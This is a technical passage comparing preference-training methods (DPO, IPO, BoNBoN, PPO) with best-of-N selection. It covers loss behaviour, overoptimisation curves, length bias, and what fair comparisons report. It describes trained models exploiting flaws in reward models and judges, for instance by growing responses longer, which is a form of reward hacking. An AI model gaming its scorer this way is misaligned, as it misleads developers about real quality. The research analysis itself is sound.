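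The DPO loss also doesn't measure win rate, and it can improve while good responses become rarer. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the preferred one to −25 and the rejected one to −35. With $\beta=0.1$, the model's predicted chance that a person would choose the preferred response rises from 50% to 73%, and the loss falls by more than half. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability has moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are better or worse. By contrast, best-of-N with a correct scorer can only make the best response more likely.

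### How even the match with best of 128 was

The remaining claim is that DPO matched best of 128. The comparison was generous to each side in different ways.

Each method used its best temperature, but DPO probably had less tuning, since it ran with the default $\beta$ while the researchers tried five values of N for the baseline.

The unknown quality of the scorer matters at least as much. With the noise-model scorer that orders 75% of random pairs correctly, best of 128 is as good on average as a perfect scorer's best of about 18. A trained model that ties with this best of 128 has therefore matched a much weaker baseline than a perfect scorer's best of 128. With a better scorer, best of 128 would beat the same trained model.

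Length may have helped DPO. In two of the four sample dialogues in the appendix, DPO's reply reached the length limit. Four samples are far too few to establish that its replies were usually longer than those selected by best-of-N. Average lengths for the two systems would have shown whether they were.

The methods differed most in computation. For each question, DPO wrote one reply and best-of-N wrote 128 using the model DPO started from. GPT-4 judged DPO's single reply about as good as the one the reward model picked from the 128, which is a clear practical win for DPO once the model is trained. This conclusion doesn't depend on PPO. It is a substantial result for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it's safer than anything the experiment implies about reinforcement learning.

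### DPO can also go too far

Best-of-N gets worse when N is too large for its scorer. DPO has a similar problem, even though it has no separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used the Reddit summaries again to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Besides DPO, they tested two related methods that use different loss functions on the same pairs: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected response, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

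As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline and hardly declined at all with IPO. When the 6.9-billion-parameter models were allowed to move further from the reference model, they often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left the slight late decline in the original dialogue experiment unexplained. The later paper reports similar trends on Anthropic-HH, so overoptimisation is now the most likely explanation, though the new experiments don't retest the original model.

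Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well. We therefore can't tell from these data whether DPO declines the way PPO does or the way best-of-N does.

In the test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still declined, and the decline may even have become steeper. DPO must be exploiting features other than length as well. Implicit reward tracked response length most closely in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference, perhaps because length is easy to learn.

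Developers can't spot the decline by checking how well the DPO model orders held-out preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO only because larger models did better on both. The training loss was no more useful. Finding the best version of a DPO model means generating responses from several versions and having someone judge them.

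Performance improved as the probabilities of preferred responses began to fall, and got worse only after they had fallen a long way, so falling probabilities weren't a reliable warning either.

A tie between DPO and best-of-N is a result for one setting of each method. Best-of-N may be short of its peak because N is small, while DPO may be past its peak because $\beta$ is low or training went on too long. Changing either method's settings could break the tie in either direction.

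### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

If best-of-N gives good responses but takes too much compute, another option is to train a model to generate the responses best-of-N would have chosen. Gui and colleagues designed a method for this called BoNBoN. The reference model generates n responses to each training prompt, and a scorer picks the best and the worst.

The simplest approach is to fine-tune on the best ones alone. This should work with unlimited data, but in their experiments it barely improved on the reference model. The method therefore also learns from the worst response. From the formula for the best-of-n distribution, they calculate how much training should change the log-probability of the best response relative to the worst. On average the increase is

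$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

The target is 1 nat at n = 2 and about 18 nats at n = 8. It is so large at n = 8 mainly because best-of-8 almost never returns the worst of its candidates. Training penalises the squared distance from this target, as IPO does, so there is no $\beta$ to tune.

On its own, this comparison has the weakness described above. A model can hit the target by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In practice, models trained this way drifted towards very long responses. BoNBoN adds the fine-tuning loss, which keeps the best response likely, to the comparison loss, which makes good use of the data.

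Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and on the Reddit summaries. On the Anthropic-HH dialogues, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than DPO or IPO for a given change in response length. DPO and IPO models with win rates similar to BoNBoN's nearly doubled the average response length.

In one of their examples, models with win rates of about 85% respond to a request for a list of dirty words. The reference model replies in three words, while BoNBoN refuses in seven, DPO takes 29 and IPO takes 55. The researchers chose the example, but it matches their averages.

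Best-of-8 had an advantage in this experiment that it wouldn't have in practice, because the same off-the-shelf reward model labelled the training pairs, chose the best and worst responses, and judged the final outputs. Best-of-8 should therefore beat the reference model 8 times out of 9, whether or not people would like its choices. The experiment is a good test of how closely BoNBoN imitates best-of-n and how well it avoids side effects, but it doesn't show that people would prefer BoNBoN's replies to DPO's.

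DPO and IPO also did much better when trained on the best and worst of eight responses from the reference model than on the dataset's original pairs. The same reward model labelled both sets, so better labels can't explain the improvement. Training on the model's own responses probably helped, as it did for iterative DPO on dialogue, and the wider quality gap between the best and worst of eight probably helped too. Part of DPO's shortfall may therefore come from the data it is usually trained on.

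### Selecting from a trained model

A developer can train a model and then apply best-of-N to it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how varied the trained model's responses still are.

Suppose training raises the average quality of responses by one standard deviation but halves their spread. With a perfect scorer, selection gives these averages, measured from the reference model's average response:

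| N | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 2.30 |

The trained model is far better with one sample and still better with 16, but the untrained model overtakes it beyond about 27, which a comparison at N = 1 would not show. The untrained model's responses vary more, so choosing the best of many samples improves its results more.

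Something similar happened to a real model. The table gives Xu and colleagues' pass@k results on CodeContest, which set the ceiling for best-of-k.

| Model | 10 programs | 100 programs | 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO with all three changes | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

With ten programs per problem, basic PPO solved more than four times as many problems as the SFT model, but with 1,000 it solved fewer. This is probably because it had become good at some problems and had stopped writing the unusual programs that would solve others. The improved PPO model stayed ahead of the SFT model throughout. With ten programs, it solved more problems than the SFT model would have solved with perfect selection from 100. So good training can help a model produce answers that selection from the original model would rarely find.

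These figures are upper limits, because a real system must choose among its samples. Xu and colleagues also had each model write 1,000 programs per problem. A filter checked them against the examples published with the problem, and ten were then run on the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none. Selection worked well with a strong model, but it could not help when the model wrote no correct programs.

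The filter in this experiment ran the programs, which makes it much harder to exploit than a reward model. When training and selection use the same flawed reward model, selection may mostly find responses that exploit the flaws further. That may be why selection after PPO was hardly better than selection alone in WebGPT, although Nakano and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A developer who combines training with selection has good reason to use a different scorer for selection.

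### What a fair comparison reports

A reader can interpret a tie with best-of-N only if the experiment's report includes the facts listed in the table. The table also shows what the DPO paper reports for its dialogue experiment.

| Item | Why it matters | DPO paper, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| N | A model can beat best of 16 and lose to best of 128 | 128, the largest value tried |
| Scorer | A weak scorer makes a weak baseline at any N | Reward model trained on the preference data; accuracy not given |
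| Judge | Its tastes may favour one method | GPT-4, asked which reply is more helpful |
| Comparison answer | A fixed opponent can hide differences between two systems | The dataset's preferred reply |
| Temperature | Selection needs variety, while single responses are often best near 0 | The best for each method |
| Response length | Judges may reward length for its own sake | Not given |
| Total compute | Equal quality may come at very different prices | Notes the cost of N samples per query; no total |

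The minimum to report about the scorer is its accuracy on held-out pairs, but its recovery on the actual candidates would be more informative. It also helps to have the judge directly compare some outputs from the trained model and best-of-N on the same prompts, and to have people check a sample of those comparisons.

Researchers should choose N, temperature, $\beta$ and the length of training on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise the method with more settings to try is more likely to score well by chance. They should also plot quality against N for both the trained model and the reference model, because the two curves may cross.

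Total compute should include the runs that didn't work. If a developer tries seven values of $\beta$, as in the study of DPO's overoptimisation, DPO's total includes all seven training runs and the judging needed to choose between them. PPO's total includes the reward model and any failed attempts to make training stable. The total for best-of-N includes the reward model and N responses to every query for as long as the system is in use.
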